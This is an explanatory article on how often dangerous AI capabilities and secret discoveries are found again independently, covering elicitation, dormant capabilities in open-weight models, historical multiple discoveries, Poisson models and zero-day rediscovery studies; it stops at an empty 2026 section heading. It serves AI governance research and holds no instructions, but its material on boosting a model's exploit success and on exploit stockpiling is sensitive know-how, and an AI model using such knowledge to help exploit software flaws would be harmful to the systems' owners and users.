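# Independent rediscovery of dangerous AI capabilities and the role of unpublished prior work

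## What counts as a dangerous AI capability that already exists out of sight?

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that would make large-scale harm materially easier, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The public usually learns of one from the developer of a new model, but the announcement date is a poor guide to when the capability first existed. Another company may already have it in an unreleased system, a government may have it in a classified programme, or it may sit unused in a model that anyone can download. Unpublished prior work is any earlier achievement of the same capability that is missing from the public record. The amount of such work matters a good deal when deciding whether to keep a capability secret, because secrecy gains little time if others already have the capability or soon will.

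In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) suggest that "large-scale" harm means tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or political disruption on the order of a war between states. They list nine kinds of dangerous capability, including finding and exploiting flaws in software, helping to build or obtain weapons, manipulating people's beliefs, and building further AI systems. Some, such as long-horizon planning, look harmless alone, but Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities. They also note that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one, so a model that lacks a necessary skill may still be dangerous when used by someone who has it.

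### How a model comes to have abilities that nobody planned

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation. Its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. In pre-training, developers have the model repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each poor prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, or reward it for good outputs such as correct answers to mathematics problems. They may then add tools and surrounding software and deploy the result. Internal deployment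 is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it is later released to the public.

Nobody writes the abilities in at any of these stages, so the developer has to test the model afterwards to find out what it can do. As Shevlane and colleagues point out, developers could therefore train a model with dangerous capabilities without seeking them. Users may later find prompting strategies that the developer never tried.

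A model's finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it has the model. Some developers publish that file, making the model open-weight, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as one that others can reuse, modify or adapt. The developer cannot recall the file afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models at only several months.

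Elicitation is the prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training that people use to make a model show what it can do, and it can completely change which capabilities a test finds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a standard test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. A later project gave the same model better surrounding software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A tester who accurately reported the 5% result would have underestimated what the model could do by a factor of twenty.

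A dormant capability is one an existing model has but no known prompt, tool or training step has yet drawn out. Since no one can list every untried prompt, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. They allow that testers could in principle rule out misuse of a given model if they were better at elicitation than any attacker, for instance because only they could train it further. Publishing the weights removes that advantage.

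The word "dormant" is hard to apply, though, because further training can add an ability as well as uncover one. If a group spends a fortune training a weak model to do something new, it would be odd to say the ability was there all along. The most workable test seems to be whether drawing the ability out costs little compared with building it from nothing. The distinction may not matter much for decisions about release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) already asked which dangerous capabilities a model "does or could" possess, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that testers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract through further training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "capability overhang" for cases where improvements after release make a model much more capable than its first safety tests showed.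 According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it remains unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

### Methods, systems and their products

When people say a capability has appeared a second time, they may mean a method, a system or a product. A method is a way of training or running models, such as rewarding correct answers until a model produces long and useful chains of reasoning. A system is a particular trained model. A product is something a system has made or found, such as a proof or a software flaw.

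Methods, systems and products differ in how hard they are to reproduce independently. A competent group that thinks of a method can often try it at small scale on equipment it already owns, though making it work in the largest models takes scarce skill. Building a system costs money every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is far cheaper, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples, but it requires access to an existing stronger model. A product may take little effort to rediscover, because any sufficiently capable person or AI system can find it. For example, a human researcher could find the same web browser flaw that an AI system found.

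For example, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached a gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. OpenAI's model was experimental and unreleased. The products were proofs, which human contestants also wrote for the same problems. The two models were separate systems. Both worked through long intermediate reasoning before answering, but outsiders do not know how similar their training methods were. Whether one company "rediscovered" the other's capability therefore depends on whether the capability means the proofs or the method, and for the method the answer is still unknown.

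The distinction also determines what secrecy or repair can achieve. Once a vendor fixes a flaw, that flaw loses most of its value to an attacker, but the system that found it can go on finding others. Even if the system is deleted, the people who trained it still know the method. Security researchers call a software flaw with no public fix a zero-day. An embargo is an agreed period in which those who know of a reported flaw keep it private while someone prepares a fix.

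### Where earlier work can sit unseen

The most obvious hidden capabilities are those kept secret deliberately. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in secret some years before academics published it. Companies also restrict access to capabilities. Anthropic at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In such cases, somebody knows about the capability and can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as an area where outsiders know especially little.

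A dormant capability in a released model is hidden in another sense, because even the model's owner does not know about it. Hobbyists found that an early language model did better at arithmetic when they had it work step by step, and the model had already been in use before anyone tried this. Nobody uses a capability while it is dormant, but once someone finds the right prompt and shares it, everyone who has downloaded the weights gains the capability on the same day.

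Some knowledge circulates among specialists without being published. In the 1950s, game theorists widely knew a result about which outcomes players can sustain when they play the same game repeatedly, but no one had published it, so it became known as the folk theorem. Similarly, if engineers at a few AI companies passed on a trick by word of mouth, dozens of people would know it, but a literature search would not find it.

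Finally, work can be public and still go unnoticed. Friends of Charles Darwin presented his and Alfred Russel Wallace's accounts of natural selection to the Linnean Society in London in July 1858, and the society printed them that year, but hardly anyone took an interest. Such work is not strictly unpublished, but a later announcement of the same achievement can look just as new to people who missed the first.

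### Ways of arriving second

Independent rediscovery means reaching the same result without access to the first finder's work or to knowledge derived from it. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiple" for a discovery that two or more parties make independently, and "singleton" for one that only one party makes. Parties who work independently have usually still read the same earlier literature and face similar problems, which is a large part of why they reach the same result.

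Secrecy can lead to independent discoveries of the same result even within one country's war effort. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalled that a type of equation he had helped to solve came up during the Second World War in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so it took the equivalent of three discoveries for all of them to get the result. He put the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more. This is one man's recollection, used to argue against military secrecy, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that secrecy can delay the spread of a result for months without preventing others from reaching it.

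Informed reproduction means reaching the same result with help from the first finder's publication or outputs, or just from knowing that it can be done. This includes distillation, even if the first developer didn't intend to help. Theft and leaks are a separate category because nobody repeats the work. A thief takes the weights or documents, while in a leak someone with access makes them public without permission. How soon either happens depends on security and people's loyalty, and very little on how difficult the original discovery was.

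An AI model may also appear to discover something that was already in its training data. This is a form of contamination, which means that the answer, or strong hints to it, appeared in the model's training data or prompt. Contamination could make a result from an old, neglected paper look like a new discovery.

News that a capability exists can help other research groups even if it contains no instructions, because a group choosing between projects does not know which of them can succeed. Suppose an attempt costs $10 million and success would be worth $50 million. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in five, so a group that puts the chance at one in ten will not try. A rival's announcement can raise that estimate above one in five. It also gives the group a reason to continue after a failed attempt, since the fault is now more likely to be in their execution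 than in the idea.

There is little direct evidence for the size of this effect. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, lists publicity about the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as one factor that sped up the arrival of similar models. He also lists sponsored computing and free software for large-scale training, so the effect of publicity is hard to isolate. It is still plausible that publicity speeds up rivals, which creates a dilemma for developers because a company that publicly explains why it is withholding a system gives its rivals some help by doing so.

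### Rates, lags and hazards

A rediscovery rate is the share of findings that another party also makes within a stated period. Readers can interpret it only if they know which kind of findings it covers and over what period. For example, a 10% rate for flaws in one web browser over a year can't be used to estimate the rate for training methods over five years. The rediscovery lag is the time between the first discovery of something and the next discovery of the same thing.

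A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something not yet found is found. At a hazard rate of 5% a month, the chance that it stays undiscovered is 0.95 for one month and 0.95^12, or 0.54, for twelve. The chance of discovery within a year is therefore 46%. Multiplying 5% by twelve gives 60%, which is too high because each month's 5% applies only if nobody has succeeded in an earlier month. The chance of discovery passes 50% during the fourteenth month and reaches 71% after two years.

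The hazard depends on how many groups are searching and how likely each is to succeed. If two groups work separately and each has a 5% chance a month, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 71%, the same as for one group over two years. Ten groups with a monthly chance of only 0.5% each have a combined chance of about 45% over a year, close to the 46% for one group at 5% a month. An announcement that draws in new searchers therefore raises the hazard even if they learn nothing from it.

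Hazards also differ from one secret to the next, so it is risky to forecast from a short record. Suppose half of all secrets have a hazard of 10% a month and the other half have a hazard of zero. The average in the first month is 5%, as before. But only 36% of the secrets come out within a year, and 46% within two, because the easy ones come out early and the others remain. Someone who assumed a constant 5% from the first month would have predicted 71% within two years.

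When a developer has just announced a capability or decided to withhold it, we need evidence about whether it already exists elsewhere, in a secret project or in weights that people have already downloaded. If it does not, we need to know how soon another group will reach it, and whether they would get there without the news. We also need to know whether outsiders could tell that the earlier work existed, or that the later group had really found the capability independently.

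## How often are discoveries made more than once?

Sociologists began counting multiples, discoveries made independently more than once, in the 1920s, during an argument over whether science depends on individual geniuses. Their lists are the oldest evidence on how likely it is that someone else has already made a group's new discovery or soon will. The lists are easy to misread, though, because they show that repeated discovery happens but not how often.

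### The lists

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to the technology writer Kelly (2010) in *Convergence*. Five people claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the earlier inventions it needs exist, regardless of who makes it.

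Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later studied 264 multiples in detail, and Merton published the count in 1961. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, and between five and nine in the other 17.

Even the best-known cases are uncertain in their details. According to Kelly, Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone three hours before Alexander Graham Bell on 14 February 1876. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), Bell applied a few hours before Gray.

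Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, most singletons, or discoveries made only once, are forestalled multiples, meaning that other people were working towards the same result and stopped when they heard that someone had reached it. The historian John Hedley Brooke thinks one of the more plausible arguments for this is that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would be odd if nobody else were likely to make their discoveries. Kelly also quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote that he had dropped a set of questions after seeing several other authors take them up.

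Scientists' anxiety is evidence only of what they believe about their rivals. The case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, is better evidence. He left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again after his death. Since he had told nobody, his success could not discourage others from working on the same problems, which makes his case a small natural experiment in withholding. But it is a single case, of an exceptional man who worked on questions that many others cared about. Merton's general claim is also hard to refute, because nobody can show that a discovery made only once would never have been made again.

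Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which researchers had hardly begun to identify. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed, so they can't say how many competent people must work on it to make a solution likely by a given date. Merton warned that if funders cut "wasteful duplication" and paid only one group per problem, the discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for some time.

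### A model based on chance

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model in which possible discoveries are apples on a tree and the people who make them are blindfolded men. If 1,000 men each grab one of 1,000 apples at random, some apples are grabbed by no one, some by one man and some by several.

Let N be the number of parties who independently make a given discovery, and let μ be the average of N over all possible discoveries. If there are many potential finders and each has a small, independent chance of success, N follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k finders is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. With μ = 1, as in Price's orchard, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that exactly one party does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

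Two different quantities follow from this, and people easily confuse them. Out of 1,000 apples, about 368 have no hand on them, 368 have one and 264 have two or more. Of the 632 apples that hands have reached, 264, or 42%, are multiples. A historian who went through every discovery that anyone had made would find this share.

The other quantity is the chance that someone else also makes a given finder's discovery. Of the 1,000 men, 368 have an apple to themselves and the other 632 share one, so the chance is 63%. In general it is 1 − e^(−μ), because one finder's success does not change the others' chances, and the probability that none of them succeeds is still e^(−μ). The 63% figure is higher than the 42% figure because a discovery with five finders counts once in the historian's list but five times in a count of finders.

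A developer deciding whether to withhold a finding is like a man with his hand on an apple, so the relevant figure is 63%. That figure includes both those who will find the same thing later and those who found it earlier and kept quiet. If the developer knew it was first, the average chance of someone else finding the same thing within the period would fall to 42%, because some first finders arrive late and leave others little time. But a developer can seldom know this when its competitors also keep secrets.

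The model also assumes that no finder hears of another's success. This assumption is poor for ordinary science, where rivals stop pursuing a result once someone publishes it, but better for secret discoveries, which rivals keep pursuing.

### Easy and hard discoveries

Price's orchard model assumes that every apple is equally easy to reach. Suppose instead that half of all possible discoveries are hard, with μ = 0.1, and the other half are easy, with μ = 1.9. The average is still 1, but now 53% of discoveries go unmade, and 60% of those that are made are multiples. The chance that someone else makes the same discovery as a given finder rises to 81%, because 95% of finders have found something from the easy half. That chance is only 10% for a hard discovery, compared with 85% for an easy one, so a developer who held a hard result and relied on the 81% average would greatly overestimate it.

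Merton's cases seem to come from a mixture of this kind. The table compares them with the numbers expected from Price's orchard model.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected with 1,000 possible discoveries and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

The totals agree at 264 only because the model assumes 1,000 apples, so the test is whether it predicts how many discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. It fits well for discoveries with few discoverers but poorly for those with many, where Merton had eleven cases and the model predicts fewer than one. Very easy or very popular problems would produce such an excess, as would historians' habit of looking harder for rival claimants when a discovery is famous.

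The psychologist Dean Simonton, who did the most work on the Poisson model, combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, for a total of 1,546 cases by Kelly's account. He found that the numbers of doublets, triplets and larger groups followed a Poisson pattern. He took this as evidence for chance, rather than for the older idea that the spirit of the times makes particular discoveries inevitable. Simonton also found that the more eminent scientists had taken part in more multiples (Lord Kelvin was in 30) and that the time between the first and last discovery in a multiple had shrunk over the centuries.

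In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner disputed the plain Poisson account. They argued that each announcement of a discovery makes another independent discovery of it less likely, and that a model that includes this effect fits the data better. Simonton defended the role of chance and later simulated six versions of the process, adding news of successes and failures, a limited supply of discoveries, and differences in how likely people were to succeed. All six produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and so on, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

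That result seems to weaken both sides. If six different processes produce the same pattern of multiples, a good fit can't show which one is at work. It also can't support the estimate that 37% of possible discoveries are never made, which comes from assuming μ = 1, not from observation. And if Brannigan and Wanner were right about communication, records of published science would understate how often people rediscover a finding that stays secret.

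### When two discoveries count as the same

Some critics doubt that the cases on the lists are really repetitions. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that a generic name such as "steamboat" can cover many different inventions. Edward Constant, a historian of technology, made a similar point in 1978 about steam turbines and water wheels, whose supposed co-inventors had built machines that differed in important ways. In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed comparing the central message of each person's work. He argued that two scientists have not made the same discovery if one builds a theory around an idea that the other mentions only in passing.

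The number of independent discoveries depends on the standard used, as a case studied by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart shows. During the Second World War, as Kelly recounts, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately derived the same formula about nuclear chain reactions. Secrecy kept them from sharing their work. A Japanese team also came close to deriving it. The six versions differed in notation, assumptions and interpretation, and only two teams used the formula in their experiments, while the other four treated it just as theory. All six made the discovery by a loose standard, but perhaps only two did by Patinkin's.

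Kelly replies that the general idea was inevitable even though the particular form was not. He cites historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, all trying to get light from electricity with different filaments, wires and bases. This answers the objection only in part, since a bulb that burns out in minutes would not have lit a city. For a dangerous capability, the sensible standard is whether the second version would make the same harm about as easy, with similar cost and reliability. A second AI system could meet this standard with a quite different design from the first, or fail to meet it with the same design.

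### What the lists leave out

The lists also can't show what share of discoveries are made more than once. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that they establish only that several people can have the same idea, since nobody compiled them from a complete survey of ideas. Historians have little reason to record an obscure result that one person found and nobody repeated, so the lists miss many discoveries made only once and make multiples look more common than they are.

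Defenders of multiples reply that the lists miss even more multiples. Kelly gives several reasons. People drop their work when they hear that someone has beaten them, and others never publish, or publish in a language few of their colleagues read. Companies and governments keep results secret. Historians read the notebooks of great scientists closely but rarely anyone else's. Once a result is well known, people who reach it independently usually can't prove that they did, so later readers treat their work as confirmation.

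Each side is right about the direction of the error it describes, but longer lists would not show which error is larger. Comparing them would require a survey of ordinary scientists, or an archive that records nearly everything in a field, including work by people who came second.

### Surveys and archives

Warren Hagstrom surveyed American scientists in 1966 and published the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60% said another scientist had published a discovery of theirs first at least once in their careers, and about a third worried that it would happen to their current work. Kelly reports a survey of 203 British high-energy physicists in which 38% said it had happened to them once and 26% more than once.

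These rates cover whole careers, so they are a poor guide to how often any single finding is anticipated. Hagstrom also asked about current projects, and 1.2% of respondents said that someone had already beaten them. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and doubles this to about 2.5% per project. That is compatible with the career rates, because a scientist who completes 36 projects, each with a 2.5% chance of being anticipated, has a 60% chance of being anticipated at least once. The survey answers depend on scientists' own judgements of whether a rival's work was the same as theirs.

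The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein avoided that problem by using the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals often require structural biologists to deposit each finished structure there, and the deposit normally stays confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had independently completed work on the same protein, or on closely related ones, before either could read the other's paper. According to Clancy, this happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

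In the Poisson model, a 2.9% share of multiples corresponds to a μ of about 0.06, far below the value of 1 in Price's orchard. The chance that a given team had a rival is then nearly 6%, about twice the share of proteins, for the same reason that 63% exceeded 42%. The estimate covers only the short time in which two teams could finish without knowing of each other, and it excludes any team that abandoned a half-finished structure on hearing that it had lost. Teams that have already finished still have good reason to publish, because the penalty for coming second is moderate. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations.

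Patents give both much lower and somewhat higher figures, depending on what is counted. Until 2013, the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two parties claimed the same invention. Clancy compares 1,329 such decisions with 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02%. He also uses the patents that examiners cited when rejecting later applications to estimate that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. He puts little weight on this estimate because some later applicants may have copied the earlier patent, and others may have found it and given up. Kelly describes a study of priority disputes in which both parties could prove they had a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. Because the study covered only disputes, its figures help estimate the time between discoveries but not how often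 rediscovery happens.

There is little direct evidence on how often someone else makes a discovery that the first discoverer kept secret, except in software, where researchers have compared private collections of flaws. Clancy makes a rough estimate by assuming that the 2–3% chance of being beaten applies every year. The chance that somebody else publishes the idea within twenty years is then only 33–46%. If the annual chance is 10%, the twenty-year chance is 88%.

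The higher figure may well be more accurate for important ideas. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting, and found that more groups worked on the more promising ones. The most popular cluster of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Hagstrom likewise found that scientists who published more and were cited more were more likely to have had someone else publish their result first. Clancy concludes that redundancy is high when people can see in advance that an idea will matter, and low when its importance becomes clear only afterwards. A dangerous AI capability could be of either type. Skill at finding software flaws is likely to appear in several places, because many companies are trying to build models that write and repair software, while an odd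 prompting trick that nobody expects to work might have only one discoverer for years.

### Research communities cut off from each other

The surveys and archives cover people who read the same journals, which secrecy can prevent. Clancy reviews research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended, whereas scientists should have kept producing much the same work if discoveries were inevitable.

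The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When travel became easier, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. This is only one story, and the divide was never complete, but it shows a large, well-funded community failing for decades to reproduce what another knew.

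Six teams of physicists derived the chain-reaction formula, although they were also cut off from one another. They probably all reached it because they shared a goal. They had read the same pre-war physics and wanted the same source of power, whereas mathematicians choose from an enormous number of possible problems. AI developers seem closer to the physicists, since they compete for similar customers and test their models on many of the same tasks. That might change if they stopped publishing for long enough for their research to diverge.

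### Published work that nobody noticed

The neglect of Darwin's and Wallace's papers in 1858 was not unusual. Merton observed that published scientific ideas often go unnoticed until someone uncovers them or independently rediscovers them. He thought this made multiple discovery useful, because a result that several people announce is more likely to get a hearing. Eugene Garfield (2004) recalls in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* that reading Merton encouraged him to look for such unwitting repetitions using the index of scientific citations he built.

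Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it receives few citations for a long time and then a great many. Qing Ke and colleagues looked for them in 2015 among some 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year, then scored how far its yearly citations fell below that line in the years between. The scores ranged continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no natural cutoff for sleeping beauties. One example, a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide, became widely cited only after graphene, a related form of carbon, attracted interest in the 2000s. Citations are an imperfect measure of attention, since people may use a method for years without citing its source.

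In other cases the pieces of a discovery are all in print, but nobody has put them together. The information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1986 he noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small clinical trial later found a benefit for some of them. He used only published papers, so anyone who read both groups could have made the same suggestion.

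## How soon does someone else find a secret software flaw?

Software flaws allow the comparison that historians of science could rarely make. A group that finds a zero-day and keeps it secret usually records the date. Other people keep searching the same program because they don't know the flaw has already been found. When one of them finds it and reports it, the vendor normally publishes a dated notice. Anyone with access to the secret collection can then check each flaw in it against the public notices. Deciding whether two people have found the same thing is also easier than it was with steamboats, because a flaw sits in a particular piece of code.

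### A secret collection checked against the public record

Few outsiders see a collection of exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws, but researchers at RAND, an American research institute, obtained one. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that a private research group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection may resemble what a capable state holds. The data leave out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to include.

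Three analysts used BUSBY's files to determine when the group found each flaw. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching public databases and mailing lists for it. They counted a flaw as public if any outsider had described it, even if that person thought it was an ordinary programming error.

By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the 207 flaws public. BUSBY had published another eight itself. The study's figure of 40% over 14 years includes those eight, and without them it is 36%. Of the remaining flaws, 66 were still secret and usable against current software, and 13 were in products that nobody maintained any more. Programmers had removed 21 by rewriting the code, apparently without noticing them. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

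### Why the same collection gives several rates

The study's two best-known results, that a secret exploit lasts 6.9 years on average and that outsiders find 5.76% of a stock of such exploits in a year, seem to conflict. At a constant hazard, an average life of 6.9 years implies a hazard of 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, which gives a 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13.5%, chance of disclosure within a year. The table lists these figures with others from the same data.

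| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0% | Share of the stock that became public in the median 30-day period |
| 0.87% | The same for the median 90-day period |
| 5.76% | The same for the median 365-day period |
| 13.5% | Chance of disclosure in a year, at the constant hazard that gives a mean life of 6.9 years |
| 21% | Chance of disclosure in the first year after BUSBY found the flaw |
| 40% | Share of all the exploits that became public over 14 years |

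The calculations use different sets of exploits. To calculate the mean life, Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits that had a known starting date and either still worked against maintained software or had become public through outsiders. About half were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers had to fit a curve to estimate how long those would last.

The 5.76% figure is based on a hypothetical organisation that checks its stock of flaws once a year and discards any that have become public. In a typical year, about 40% of that stock consisted of flaws in abandoned products, flaws in rewritten code and flaws of unknown status, which could hardly ever count as newly disclosed. Leaving these out would raise the figure to nearly 10%.

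Most of the remaining gap probably comes from using a median. Disclosures were unevenly spread, and a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. The problem is clearest in the 30-day figure, which is zero because outsiders found none of BUSBY's flaws in at least half of the months, even though they found some in other months.

For someone who has just found a flaw, the relevant figure is the risk of disclosure in the first year. Of the 127 exploits, 26 became public in their first year, a risk of 21% after adjusting for those that the study followed for less than a year. In each of the next four years, outsiders disclosed only 8% to 12% of those that were still secret. We would expect this drop if some flaws are much easier to find than others, although the sample is small enough for chance to explain part of it. Ablon and Bogart judged the risk to be roughly constant over time,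 but their fitted curve overestimates the share of exploits still secret during the first two years.

The 21% may be too high, because the 127 exploits exclude 58 others that were in abandoned or rewritten code or had an uncertain status. If all 58 had stayed secret for their first year, the risk would be 14%. So a new BUSBY exploit had roughly a 14% to 21% chance of becoming public within a year, and a 4% to 6% chance within 90 days.

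These rates are several times those for the whole stock of flaws, which people have sometimes applied to new flaws. In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, Clary (2017) put the risk of rediscovery in "the first ninety days" at less than one percent. (The VEP is how US agencies decide whether to tell vendors about flaws they find.) He concluded that the agencies might be "stockpiling just enough". He may still be right, since a valuable exploit could be worth a 20% risk, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the risk were below one percent.

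### Which secrets last

Exploit lifetimes also vary widely around the average. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter of exploits become public within about 18 months, half within five years, and a quarter only after nine and a half years or more. They could not tell in advance which would last. The type of flaw, the operating system, the kind of attack and whether the program's source code was public made no statistically clear difference. But the analysis included only 63 disclosures, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

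BUSBY bought nine exploits from outside researchers, and seven of them became public at an average age of about 17 months. The sample is very small, but one explanation for their poor survival is that flaws offered for sale tend to be easier to find.

News of one flaw also seems to help people find others nearby. Ablon and Bogart identified 24 exploits whose flaws lay close in the code to others that had become public. Security patches had exposed 13 of the 24, compared with a third of the whole collection. Researchers told them that a published flaw draws many people to the same piece of code. After it emerged that Stuxnet, a worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, relied on flaws in the handling of fonts, so many people looked for similar flaws that almost none were left. These later finds are closer to informed reproduction than to independent rediscovery, because the searchers knew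 where to look.

### Rival secret collections

Ablon and Bogart originally wanted to learn how often two rival states hold the same flaw. They had only one secret collection, so they used public disclosures as a stand-in for what a rival might find, which they called a "weak assumption". Two secret groups may use similar methods to look for similar flaws, which would increase the overlap between their collections. But a group that already has a few working exploits for a product has little reason to search for others, and this would reduce the overlap. One team of exploit developers claimed that others found its flaws less than once a year.

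The data leave out discoveries by people who also kept them secret. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and used it undetected, the analysts would have listed that flaw as still secret. So the rates are better read as the chance that someone finds a flaw and makes it public, which is lower than the chance that someone finds it.

### Repeat reports to software makers

Most other evidence comes from software maintainers. Many invite outside researchers to report flaws, often for a reward known as a bug bounty, and keep a record of the reports. When a second person reports a flaw already on file, the record shows a rediscovery.

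In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for repeat discoveries among more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of these flaws, 12.7% had each been found independently by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome between 2009 and 2017, 14% for Firefox, and 21.9% for Android between 2016 and 2017.

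Those figures come from a revision published in October 2017. The original version, from July, gave a widely quoted rate of 15% to 20%, which the revision replaced. For the original, Herr and colleagues relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates. Google's own testing system had automatically generated many of these duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. For the revision, the researchers checked the records by hand, kept only cases with two different finders, and added newly accessible records, and the rates for both browsers fell.

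Earlier estimates were lower. Herr and colleagues describe a 2005 paper by Andy Ozment, who counted how often Microsoft credited more than one finder in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The average was just under 8%. Ablon and Bogart report that a 2013 study by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found a rate of roughly 2.25% to 5% in programmes that pay for reports of flaws.

These figures are all shares of flaws. The chance that someone else also found a given finder's flaw is higher, as it was in Price's orchard. Suppose 127 of 1,000 flaws have two or more finders. The other 873 produce one report each, while the 127 produce at least 254, so at least 22% of the reports concern a flaw that someone else also reported.

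The 12.7% from bug trackers and the 5.76% from BUSBY measure different things. Trackers record few repeat reports once a fix is out, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already gone. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat reports arrived within a month of the first report, probably in part because quick fixes prevented later ones. BUSBY's flaws stayed open for years, so outsiders had much longer to find them.

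The searchers differ as well. People who report flaws for a reward compete to find whatever is easiest, often by fuzzing, or automatically feeding a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Some exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they took pride in never using automated tools, because reading code by hand leads them to flaws that others miss. A bug tracker is therefore most informative about popular searches over a few weeks, and BUSBY's record about harder searches over several years, though neither includes people who tell nobody what they found.

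Herr and colleagues mention one small comparison between parties that keep the flaws they find secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and the leak included five serious flaws. Someone had already discovered one of the five in use, and the software's vendor had patched it. That gives a rediscovery rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on it because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its flaws the five represent.

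Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years before Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within a few days of each other. The timing may have been luck, but it could also be that everyone's chance of finding the flaw had risen at once, for instance because more people had started to examine the same code.

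### Duplicate reports in 2026

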